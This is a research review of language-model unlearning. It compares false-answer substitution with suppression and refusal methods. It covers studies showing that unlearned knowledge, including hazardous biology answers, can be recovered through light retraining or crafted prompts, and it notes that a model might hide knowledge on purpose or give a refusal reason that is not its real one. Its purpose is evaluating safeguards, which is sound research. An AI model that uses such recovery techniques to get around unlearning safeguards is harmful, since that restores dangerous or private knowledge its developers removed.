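Sun and colleagues tested DF-MCQ on ten people from a Wikipedia-based benchmark and compared it with WHP+, a successor to the Harry Potter method that trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 92.7% of open questions about the ten people after DF-MCQ, and 9.2% after WHP+. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 88.2% and 12.3%. The training did not directly target refusal, but the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model declined to write a passage about the person, so they selected for refusal to some extent.

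On the multiple-choice probes, the original Llama model scored 74%. WHP+ reduced this to 37%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing, and for one pair of people it raised the score from 49% to 72%. DF-MCQ scored 19%. These results are good evidence that obfuscation can leave a fact recoverable, though DF-MCQ had an advantage because it was trained on questions in the same format.

The yes-or-no results are less clear. After WHP+, the model answered "yes" for every place, true or false. Sun and colleagues count this against obfuscation, but a model that answers "yes" for every birthplace doesn't reveal the real one. After DF-MCQ, the model was close to maximum uncertainty on these probes, but when forced to choose, it answered "yes" to 78% of the true statements and to between 58% and 66% of the false ones, which suggests that a trace of the knowledge remained. There were only 23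 true statements, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

DF-MCQ also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about other facts from the same Wikipedia pages, from 77% to 63%, a bigger loss than WHP+ caused. The study tested only facts about people, and only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues see no sharp boundary between the two processes, since a very large number of false answers would in theory also flatten the distribution. The comparison did not include AltPO and CiPO, which penalise the true answer or train against the model's own attempts.

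### Whether ignorance comes naturally

Sun and colleagues assume that a modern chatbot that doesn't tend to hallucinate will decline when it lacks an answer, which would make refusal a sign of real unlearning. Current models often don't behave this way. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. The models invented code in 54% of responses and refused in 31%. This supports the argument that a model never trained on the knowledge would more naturally guess than refuse.

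Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *LUNAR*. They want an unlearned model to say that it cannot answer, in a way that fits the question, and they describe a model never trained on the data as doing this. But when they asked their own retrained comparison model for the date of a fictional contract from 1998, it made up a date in 2002. The model treated with LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date.

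LUNAR shifts the model's activations on the forget set towards those it produces for either harmful requests or questions about imaginary things. When the researchers use harmful requests, they choose a layer at which the reply mentions missing information rather than danger. The model then claims ignorance while in a state that normally leads it to refuse on safety grounds, so its stated reason for refusing may not be the real one.

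Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* that the never-trained model may also be the wrong standard. Their method reduces the model's attention to the words that carry a fact, so that it forgets "through omission rather than substitution". It scored 0.17 on the usual test of similarity to a retrained model, compared with 0.89 for a rival method called ULD. But when asked where a fictional author from Brussels was born, the ULD model output "London", while Tan and colleagues' model output "Nobody knows."

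Using GPT-4 as a judge, Tan and colleagues found no hallucinations in their model's replies to the original questions, and a rate of 5% to 7% when the wording changed. But "Nobody knows" isn't true, because the author presumably knows. A careful reader would treat it differently from "I don't know", which is a claim about the model rather than the world. Tan and colleagues also accept that traces of the knowledge may survive inside the model.

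### What users can tell

A substitute is designed to look like any other answer. Suppose a chatbot is right about people's birthplaces 95% of the time, and a user has learned to rely on it. The user will trust the substitute "London" as much as any other reply, although it is certainly wrong. Checking another source would reveal the error, but the user has no reason to check. "I don't know" leaves the user no worse informed than before and gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

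*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people judge false answers. In the study, 599 American adults each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with a mixture of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. On a five-point scale, people rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, but the average false answer still scored roughly 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. Many people have some background knowledge on general questions like these. A user asking about a stranger's birthplace would have less knowledge with which to judge the answer.

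The participants were nevertheless more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A developer who relies on user ratings will therefore tend to favour substitution, even though the people giving the ratings can partly tell that the answers are worse. With two refusals in 18 questions, giving a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5. With four refusals, it made no clear difference. Most users would seldom ask about a forgotten topic, so the result for two refusals is probably the relevant one for unlearning.

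Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals neither increased people's trust in the system's other answers nor significantly lowered their overall opinion of it.

A developer might try to make substitution honest by warning users about it. A general notice that some answers are deliberately false would give users reason to doubt every answer, because they couldn't tell which ones were false. Attaching a notice to each false answer would solve that problem but would also reveal what the developer had removed, and the user would learn no more from the false answer than from a refusal.

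## The case for taking the knowledge out

A model may still contain a person's true birthplace even if it gives a false one or says "I don't know." On the strictest view of unlearning, the model has not forgotten the birthplace while someone can recover it from the model's weights (its parameters). Deeb and Roger (2024) set out this view most explicitly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They accept that hiding an answer may sometimes be enough for safety. But hidden knowledge can return if a user finds the right prompt or trains the model a little further, and nobody can try every prompt in advance.

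### A standard for removal

Deeb and Roger use the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948, as an example. Suppose the true date had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the trained model's weights and $U$ is the unlearning method. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The standard applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

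Substitution can fail this standard because a developer who picks a substitute for being false leaves a clue to the truth. If the only options are 1948 and 1949, anyone who knows this can infer the real date from a model trained to answer 1949. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) makes a similar point about replacing every Harry Potter fact with its opposite, since an attacker who noticed could swap the answers back. The problem is much smaller for a birthplace, because ruling out one city leaves thousands.

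Nobody can calculate mutual information for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They apply unlearning to a set of facts unrelated to each other, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model the facts it is tested on, so good results must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on the dates of historical events, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and a simple form of substitution that trained the model on every wrong option of each multiple-choice question. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. In one test, the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but most of the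 forgotten dates were still recoverable.

The result for substitution is weaker evidence than it looks. Training on all the wrong options singles out the right one as the only option left out, and this method had lowered accuracy less than the other two to begin with. Deeb and Roger did not test a method like AltPO, which also lowers the probability of the true answer.

The result was very different for one dataset of invented people's years of birth, which the model had learned through brief fine-tuning. The recovery rate for substitution and gradient ascent was below 35%, when guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to undo. Facts about TOFU's fictional authors are also learned through fine-tuning, so the AltPO and MEOW results probably overstate how well those methods would remove something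 the model learned in its original training.

### How forgotten answers come back

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether harmless text could restore forgotten knowledge. They briefly trained unlearned models on material related to the forgotten subject but without the answers.

One of their experiments used the Harry Potter substitution method of 2023. After unlearning, Llama 2 7B gave "Emily" as the name of the character who campaigns for house-elf rights. The researchers then trained the model further on text from which they had removed every sentence naming Hermione Granger, and it gave her name again. The substitute had therefore hidden the name without removing it. The name returned in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

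Suppression methods did no better. A language model graded Zephyr 7B's answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The score was 5.9 before unlearning and fell to between 1.1 and 2.2 after each of five suppression methods. Further training on general public information raised it to between 5.0 and 6.2. The grades measured how relevant and useful an answer was, not whether it contained a particular fact, so some of the gain may have come from the new text.

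A test on memorised passages is more convincing. The researchers trained a model until it could recite an excerpt from one of the novels, then had it unlearn the excerpt. Its score for overlap with the original wording fell from 0.84 to 0.23 or less. Training the model on general facts about three main characters then raised the score to between 0.44 and 0.78, depending on the unlearning method. Nobody could reconstruct a novel's sentences from such facts. Hu and colleagues conclude that current methods obscure a model's outputs but do not reliably remove its knowledge.

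In a smaller experiment, researchers tested how the links between pieces of knowledge affect recovery. They trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, made it forget the pair, and then retrained it on text that contained only "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times per list, "Mark" came back in every test at the deepest level of retraining, but when the pair had appeared only once, "Mark" never came back. This suggests that a fact with few connections may be harder to recover through related text.

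Connections between facts can't explain Deeb and Roger's results, because they chose unrelated facts. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning adds a single inhibitor shared by all the forgotten facts, so retraining on some of them removes the inhibitor and the others return too.

Recovery doesn't always require further training. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt. They tested six unlearning methods, including RMU and versions of negative preference optimization, on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find which words a model relied on, they removed each word from the question in turn and measured how much less likely the answer became. On questions about news articles, models relied on largely the same words as before unlearning in about 70% of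 the cases where they remembered the answer, but in only 35% of the cases where they had forgotten it.

Prompts that drew attention back to those words recovered, on average, 51% of forgotten answers about news, 31% about the Harry Potter books and 54% about hazardous biology. The biology figure may be too high, because the questions were multiple-choice and the researchers tried several prompts for each one, so some recoveries could be lucky guesses. They also used the original model to find the important words, which an outsider would not normally have access to. Still, the results for news and books show that some knowledge survives and that prompts can recover it.

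The dilemma in the paper's title is between unlearning too little and damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues saved each model at five points during training and measured how many forgotten answers they could recover and how many of its replies were irrelevant or meaningless. With one version of negative preference optimization, the answers were easy to recover early in training, and many replies were meaningless by the end. RMU did less damage, but with more training the answers were still almost as easy to recover. None of the six methods did well on both measures. Zhang and colleagues blame losses that penalise every word in a forgotten text, not just the words that carry the fact. They didn't test a substitution method, which might avoid the meaningless replies but would not necessarily make the original answers harder to recover.

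### Whether unlearning changes the right weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights store a particular fact, so it is hard to check whether unlearning has changed them. *LACUNA* (July 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the weights in advance. The researchers took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. During training, each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The groups to be forgotten and the groups to be kept therefore used different weights.

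They then scored how well each unlearning method found the right weights. The score is roughly the probability that the method changed a random weight from the forget set's share more than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the main test, on email addresses in a model of 1 billion parameters, the best of three leading methods was SimNPO, a refinement of negative preference optimization, which scored 0.515. The researchers told a comparison method which weights to change, and it scored 0.915. But the two methods did almost equally well when judged by the models' answers about the forgotten people, so question-and-answer tests alone would have missed the difference.

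The researchers next trained the unlearned models on other people's details and tried to extract the forgotten ones. The comparison method leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and the other two methods leaked a large share. But SimNPO resisted recovery of numerical details as well as the comparison method. So a method that misses the right weights can still make knowledge hard to recover. Scattering the details across randomly chosen weights is also artificial, and *LACUNA* acknowledges that ordinary models may not store a memory in any one place. If they don't, more precise targeting may not help much.

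### Telling true facts from false ones

Roger lists replacing true facts with well-made false ones as one of several promising ways to remove knowledge, because a model that can't tell which of its beliefs are false is almost as limited as one with no knowledge of the subject. The original fact might still leave a trace, but the model couldn't identify it as the true one.

Roger later proposed a test for this. A developer teaches a model 100 false facts, trains it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and tests it on the other 50. If the model does no better than chance on those, it has probably lost the ability to tell which facts are true. If it does well, something in the weights still separates the true facts from the false ones.

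This test is stricter than asking the model questions, which shows only what it tends to answer. A model might answer "1949" every time, and even defend that date in an argument, while the true date is still in its weights. In Roger's test, the training rewards the model for using anything it still knows, so the tester doesn't have to find a prompt that elicits the true date. The training also makes it harder for a model to hide knowledge on purpose. Since the last 50 facts aren't used in the training, the model can't succeed by memorising the answers.

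Roger expected existing models with implanted facts to fail. Slocum and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, using synthetic document finetuning to put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

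A probe is a weaker test than Roger's because it only reads the activations and doesn't train the model. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models treated with RMU, although attackers can still extract the knowledge. Some of the facts that the probes didn't flag might therefore fail Roger's test. The model may also believe some of the facts that the probes flagged. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which may have helped the probes identify the false facts. Slocum and colleagues included true facts taught in the same way to reduce this problem.

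The model had never learned what really happened in the later events, so there was no knowledge to remove. The results for the earlier events are more relevant to unlearning, and they suggest that replacing knowledge comes closest to removing it when the model had learned little about the subject in the first place. The probes detected the false facts that contradicted basic science or well-established technical knowledge.

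### What developers can achieve

Defenders of substitution can reply that methods meant to erase knowledge fail the same tests. RMU and gradient ascent did not clearly beat training on wrong answers in Deeb and Roger's experiments, and Hu and colleagues reversed every suppression method they tried on Zephyr. Realistically, a developer with a finished model has to choose among methods that all leave something behind, and should compare them by how they affect ordinary users, how much other knowledge they damage and how difficult they make recovery.

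This is a good argument about which method to use, but it doesn't justify a developer's claim that the knowledge is gone. Bogen and colleagues reserve the word "removal" for methods that keep chosen examples out of the training data, or provably come close to the same result. They use "suppression" more broadly than this report does, for anything that makes unwanted output less likely, from further training to filters placed around a model. By their definition, substitution and nearly all unlearning of language models are suppression. They think these methods are more like alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, than like forgetting.

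Removal also has limits, because deleting particular examples from the training data does not remove every conclusion that the remaining data supports. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had taken and shared photographs that show the character. Similarly, a model retrained without one person's medical data might still infer that person's illness from data about similar people and details in the prompt.

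A commenter on Roger's essay also objected that the retraining test may be too strict. Even a perfect removal of Harry Potter might leave a gap in the model's knowledge so distinctive that the model could fill it in again from a little related text. The commenter suggested filling the gap with synthetic data, which would make substitution part of the removal. Roger replied that if the gap is so easy to fill, an attacker could fill it too. That reply is fair when attackers are the concern, but some knowledge is removed for other reasons.

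### When recovery matters

Recovery matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then train the model further, and the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their servers face a similar risk, though they can inspect the training data and refuse it. Zhang and colleagues' results show that determined users may be able to recover the knowledge without training the model. Hu and colleagues note that prompt filters could block a simple attempt to use recovered knowledge, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

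The choice also depends on the kind of knowledge. Some people will work to recover hazardous technical knowledge, so replacing it gives little protection in an open model if brief retraining can undo the replacement. This is the strongest reason to filter such material out before training. Someone may also be determined to recover a private address, and a single success may do all the harm.

It hardly matters whether someone can recover an outdated fact about a drug from the model. The developer wants patients to receive current advice, and the old advice isn't secret. The plot of a well-known novel is also easy to find elsewhere. But it can matter whether long passages of the novel's text remain in the weights, because a court may treat memorised text there as a copy, as one in Munich did with song lyrics. A legal duty to remove personal data could also apply even if nobody is likely to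 look for the data.

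## How far a false answer disturbs other knowledge

Facts in a language model imply and support one another, so replacing one may leave contradictions in the model. Fixing them means changing more facts, and each change can do damage of its own. The risk grows the more connected the replaced fact is to others.

### Facts as a graph

Researchers often represent knowledge as a graph, in which each person, place or thing is a point and each fact is a labelled line between two points. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) write a fact as a triplet $(e, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit $\delta$ changes the object.

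Suppose a developer changes the novelist Stephen King's birthplace to Beijing. Beijing is in China, so his country of birth has to change too. His citizenship doesn't have to change, because a child born abroad can inherit American citizenship. But then he would need to have had an American parent living in Beijing at the time, which is also false and would require changes to other facts.

Cohen and colleagues define an edit's *ripple effect*, $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$, as the set of other facts that the model must add, change or delete because of the edit. The edit's *severity* is the number of facts in that set, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes much less. Edits to facts about famous entities tend to be more severe, since the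 model has learned more about them.

Cohen and colleagues built 5,000 edits, with questions about facts up to two links away, to test three editing methods. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but often failed to change the facts that followed from it. Edits to frequently mentioned entities produced more logical errors. Editing is meant to correct or update a model, but a developer who uses substitution to make a model forget has the same problem.

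*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that an editor works forwards from a changed fact to its consequences, whereas someone erasing a fact has to work backwards to the remaining facts from which the model could reconstruct it. Substituting a false answer arguably requires both adding its consequences and removing any remaining evidence for the true answer.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) measured the backward problem in *GONE*, using facts from the public database Wikidata. They trained models to forget a fact using only direct questions, then asked about it in other ways. After Llama 3 8B was trained with negative preference optimization, much of the knowledge was still available through indirect questions. The model's forgetting score rose from 0.07 to 0.64 on direct questions, but only from 0.10 to 0.21 on questions that approached the same fact from the other end, and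 from 0.11 to 0.41 on questions that took two or three steps to reach it.

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that logically follow from it, but whether they change partly depends on how the model stores them. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) gives the example of changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, after which the model's answer about his main language should change to Arabic. Training on a text pushes each of the model's parameters up or down, and the *gradient* is the list of these pushes. Similar gradients for the two facts were the best sign that such a change would spread. If the gradients differ, the model's answer about his citizenship may change to Syrian while its answer about his main language remains English.

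### Forgetting in sparse and dense networks

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, tested whether connected facts are harder to forget. To fully control the connections, they invented contracts between companies, or between companies and employees. The names are random strings such as "Empblq LLC", which no model could have seen. Each contract has 20 details, such as the price and the date, and one question about each. The contracts form a graph in which companies are the points and contracts are the lines, or *edges*.

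They define the interconnection of a contract $e$ as

$$\deg(e)=\sum_{v\in e}\deg(v)-1$$

where $v$ runs over the two parties and $\deg(v)$ is the number of contracts that a party has signed. Company A has 8 contracts and company B has 7, so the contract between them has a degree of 8 + 7 − 1 = 14. Company C's only contract is with A, and that contract has a degree of 8.

The researchers trained models on all the contracts, made them forget one, and measured the result with a *deviation score*:

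$$DS=100\sqrt{R_{\text{forget}}^2+(1-R_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

$R$ is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. A score of 0 means that the model has lost everything in the forget set and kept everything else. After unlearning the contract between A and B by gradient ascent, Llama 2 7B had an $R_{\text{forget}}$ of 0.521 and an $R_{\text{retain}}$ of 0.845, for a score of 54.4. The score for the contract between A and C was 33.1. Across five methods and three models, the better-connected contract had the worse score in 14 of 15 comparisons.

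A second experiment compared three networks of ten companies that differed in density. The sparsest was a chain with 9 contracts, the middle one had 21 contracts according to the main text and 27 according to the appendix, and the densest had 45, one between every pair of companies. With gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, the deviation score rose from 43.0 in the sparsest network to 46.9 in the middle one and 57.6 in the densest. Accuracy on the retain set stayed above 0.99 throughout, so the scores rose because the model forgot less. Results varied considerably between runs, but gradient ascent showed the same upward trend on both of the other models.

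These experiments measured how hard it is to forget connected facts, and none of them involved false answers. Qiu, Shen and colleagues tested two preference-based methods. The first trained the model to prefer "I don't know", and the second, negative preference optimization, used no alternative answer. Density hardly affected the first method, which scored 22.1, 22.0 and 23.0 on Llama 2. The researchers suggest this is because "I don't know" gives the model an answer to move towards. Substitution also provides an answer, so it might remove a well-connected fact fairly easily too. But unlike "I don't know", which implies nothing about any other contract, a false price implies a false total.

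The researchers also put real names into the dense network. A contract was usually harder to forget when one of the parties was Goldman Sachs than when it was William Shakespeare, and Goldman Sachs has about 1.5 times as many web search results. This is weak evidence about real knowledge because the contracts were still invented, the researchers tested only two names, and the order reversed for some methods.

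In TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors behind most of the evidence for substitution, authors from the United States share a country with several others, while some authors are the only one from theirs. This made almost no difference to forgetting, with scores of 40.8 and 37.4 for gradient ascent. Success on TOFU is therefore weak evidence about connected knowledge.

Damage can also spread between facts that have no connection in the graph. When Llama 2 forgot a sales contract by gradient ascent, its accuracy fell to 0.77 on a sales contract between two unrelated companies, but only to 0.96 on an unrelated employment contract. When it forgot an employment contract, the pattern reversed. The affected contracts shared no party with the forgotten ones and resembled them only in form, so counting the links to a fact may underestimate how much else will change.

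### What substitution costs

Ye and colleagues tested false answers directly, using questions about 200 public figures from a benchmark called *RWKU* (2024). They compared seven methods, three of them forms of substitution. To measure the damage per unit of forgetting, they defined the *Retain Cost*:

$$C_r=\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

$\Delta_f$ is the fall in accuracy on the forget set, and $\Delta_r$ is the fall on the retain set. Plain substitution (ordinary training on false passages about a person) reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 0.923 to 0.624 on the forget set and from 0.921 to 0.532 on the retain set. Its Retain Cost, $\Delta_r / \Delta_f$, is therefore 0.389 / 0.299 = 1.30. For gradient ascent, it is 0.128 / 0.455 = 0.28.

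| Llama 3 8B after | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the retain set | Retain Cost | Score for avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Refusal training | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Preference for refusals | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
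| AltPO | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Preference for false passages | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Plain substitution | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

After plain substitution, the model did worse on the facts it was supposed to keep than on those it was supposed to forget. The same happened on Mistral 7B, where the Retain Cost was 1.60. The retain set's 11,379 questions match the set that *RWKU* provides for testing damage to neighbouring knowledge, although Ye and colleagues describe the retain set as unrelated knowledge. The Retain Cost here therefore mostly measures harm to nearby facts.

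The ratio is flawed because it treats every point of forgetting as equally hard to achieve. AltPO caused more forgetting than any other method, and the last few points may do the most damage. Plain substitution caused very little forgetting, so its ratio is high partly because the denominator is small. AltPO's ratio of 0.61 is not much higher than the 0.54 for a preference method that teaches refusals. The two methods with the highest ratios both train on whole passages, while AltPO trains on short answers. A passage about a person contains many false claims, so there are more ways for them to disagree.

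### Substitutes that contradict each other

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the harm to *knowledge conflict*, which can be explicit or implicit. If one training passage says that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another says Tokyo, the conflict is explicit. It is implicit if no two passages directly disagree but they can't all be true. For example, changing King's father and grandfather separately may produce an impossible family tree. Implicit conflicts are harder to find because they are spread over several passages, and some methods write each false answer independently.

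Ye and colleagues looked for the effects of conflict by comparing the gradients of two passages at a time. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when both gradients push the parameters in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of pairs of false passages. The researchers argue that opposing gradients partly cancel out, make training unstable and disturb the parameters more than necessary, which would damage other knowledge.

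They then wrote substitutes that did not conflict, in three steps:

1. They extracted facts such as the birth date, birthplace, education and family relationships from a description of the person.
2. A language model replaced all of these with false values that had to agree with one another, so that a birthplace of Beijing went with China as the country.
3. A language model wrote 500 passages from the false profile. A pattern-matching program checked each one against it, and passages that failed the check had to be written again.

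Almost no pairs of these passages had opposing gradients, and their average similarity was 0.69. The researchers next trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of the consistent passages and the original ones. The last column below shows the Retain Cost calculated from their results, using the same starting accuracies as before.

| Share of consistent passages | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the retain set | Retain Cost |
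|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

These are separate runs from those in the earlier table, which is why plain substitution costs 0.80 here and 1.30 there. Within this table, removing all the conflicts lowered the cost by about a fifth:

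$$\frac{0.921-0.572}{0.923-0.488}=0.80\qquad\qquad\frac{0.921-0.566}{0.923-0.376}=0.65$$

The whole improvement comes from the denominator. Conflict-free substitutes made the model forget more about the person, but they did not make unlearning any safer for neighbouring facts, since accuracy on the retain set hardly changed (from 0.572 to 0.566).

Forgetting improved clearly only when every passage was consistent, which supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result. The conclusion doesn't hold for the retain set, where accuracy was highest with 10% of the conflicting passages still in the mixture. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them may not mean much.

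Consistency may have done so little for neighbouring facts because the pipeline makes the false claims agree with one another but not with the rest of the model's knowledge. All 500 passages can agree that King was born in Beijing while everything the model knows about his relatives still places the family in the United States. Removing this conflict would mean rewriting the facts about his relatives too, and then those about the people connected with them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they dealt only with neat attributes such as birthplaces and schools, and that chains of cause and effect in ordinary text remain a major challenge. Their pipeline also needs a language model to write and rewrite passages for every target, work that suppression and refusal training avoid.

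### More invention on unrelated questions

The last column of the table of methods shows *hallucination spillover*. The scores come from HaluEval, which contains general user queries unrelated to the 200 public figures, with both accurate and invented responses. A higher score means less hallucination. Llama 3 scored 0.71 before unlearning and about 0.66 after either suppression method, but only between 0.38 and 0.45 after the three substitution methods. Ye and colleagues argue that repeated training on false statements teaches a model a general habit of inventing things, much as refusal training can teach it a habit of refusing.

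They also divide the fall in this score by the amount of forgetting to get a *Hallucination Cost*. Their figures give 0.11 for gradient ascent, 0.40 for AltPO and 1.09 for plain substitution. The paper lists 1.24 for plain substitution, which doesn't match its own numbers.

Both refusal methods appeared to make Llama 3 more truthful than the original, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the models were refusing too often and that this raises their HaluEval scores. The results on Mistral were less uniform. Plain substitution lowered the score there by 0.11, about as much as the preference for refusals did, while AltPO lowered it by 0.25 and the preference for false passages by 0.48. Substitution did the most harm overall, but its effect varied considerably with the model and the method.

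Spillover may be a stronger objection to substitution than knowledge conflict, because better data might not prevent it. Even a perfectly consistent false biography trains the model on false statements, and Ye and colleagues don't report HaluEval scores for the conflict-free passages. They think excessive refusals are fairly easy to correct with further training, but lost truthfulness is hard to restore.

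### Whether neighbouring beliefs follow

A substitute would contradict less of a model's other knowledge if the model adjusted its related beliefs by itself. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online essay, tested this using synthetic document finetuning on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The false claims were about baking (for example, that cake batter should contain frozen butter), the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical expressions whose results depend on where they are calculated.

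The experiment measured belief with a probe that reads the model's internal activations $a$ and estimates the probability that the model treats a statement as true:

$$\hat y=\sigma(w^\top a),\qquad w=\mu_T-\mu_F$$

$\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are the average activations for known true and false statements, so $w$ is the direction that separates them. For each claim, the researcher had a language model write 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements, then checked them by hand. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula.

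This table shows the average change in estimated probability after training:

| False claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

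The smaller model adjusted its beliefs about the consequences of the false claim in the right direction every time, but its beliefs about unrelated statements also changed. The larger model's beliefs about unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but it properly adjusted its beliefs about the consequences only for the mathematics claim, even though it accepted the other claims too. A developer would want the model to update its beliefs about the consequences and leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

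Two models are too few to establish an effect of model size, and Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled ripple effects better. Some of the supposed consequences were also only weakly implied. Astronomers could easily discover a dwarf planet without any school changing its curriculum, so a model that states the discovery but not the curriculum change isn't really inconsistent.

The essay also reports that training on false claims narrowed the gap between the model's ratings of true and false statements in general. The 8B model rated simple true statements an average of 0.88 higher than simple false ones before training, and between 0.67 and 0.78 higher afterwards. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations did not narrow the gap, which fits the idea of hallucination spillover. But training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so falsehood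 can't be the only cause. Any training on unusual material might have some of this effect.

### The four targets compared

No study appears to have compared how interconnected all four targets are. The closest, *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), tested unlearning on invented short stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Some kinds of text were harder to forget than others, but the study didn't measure how connected each kind was. It tested only suppression methods and included no hazardous material. The real biographies had also been in the model's original training data, so any extra difficulty in forgetting them might have come from repetition rather than connections.

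The ranking below, from least to most connected, is therefore largely a judgement.

| Target | Main connections | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Almost none for a phone number, many for a life story | Substitution damages facts close to public figures | A private identifier can change by itself |
| Copyrighted fiction | Many within the story, few outside it | Nothing on connections | A changed plot leaves most real-world facts alone |
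| Factual claims | From a handful to a whole science | Three false claims in two small models, with uneven effects on related beliefs | The more a claim explains, the more a substitute must change |
| Hazardous technical knowledge | Many, to ordinary science | Damage from other unlearning methods spreads to nearby topics | False answers would spread too, or contradict what remains |

Personal information comes first because of identifiers such as phone numbers. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition that used the same kind of invented biographies, a phone number is ten random digits, and nothing else in the biography depends on it. Other details are connected even there. The email addresses all have the form firstname_lastname@me.com, so a model that had lost one could work it out from the name. Real home addresses also imply a town and a region. The facts in a public figure's biography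 are much more closely connected, and the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that substitution is a poor choice for them.

The facts in a novel depend heavily on one another but fairly little on facts outside it. If a developer changes who committed the murder in a mystery, the motive, the clues and the last chapter all have to change, but the boiling point of water does not. The novel's fame matters more than its length, because a false plot for a well-known book would also contradict descriptions of the book elsewhere, while one for an obscure short story would not. Ramakrishna and colleagues used newly invented stories because material from the Harry Potter books also appears in places such as Wikipedia and social media.

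Factual claims vary so much in how far they affect other knowledge that their average means little. The withdrawal of one drug affects what a model should say about that drug and a few related ones. A false law of gravity would affect most of physics, so it would disturb more knowledge than many pieces of hazardous knowledge would.

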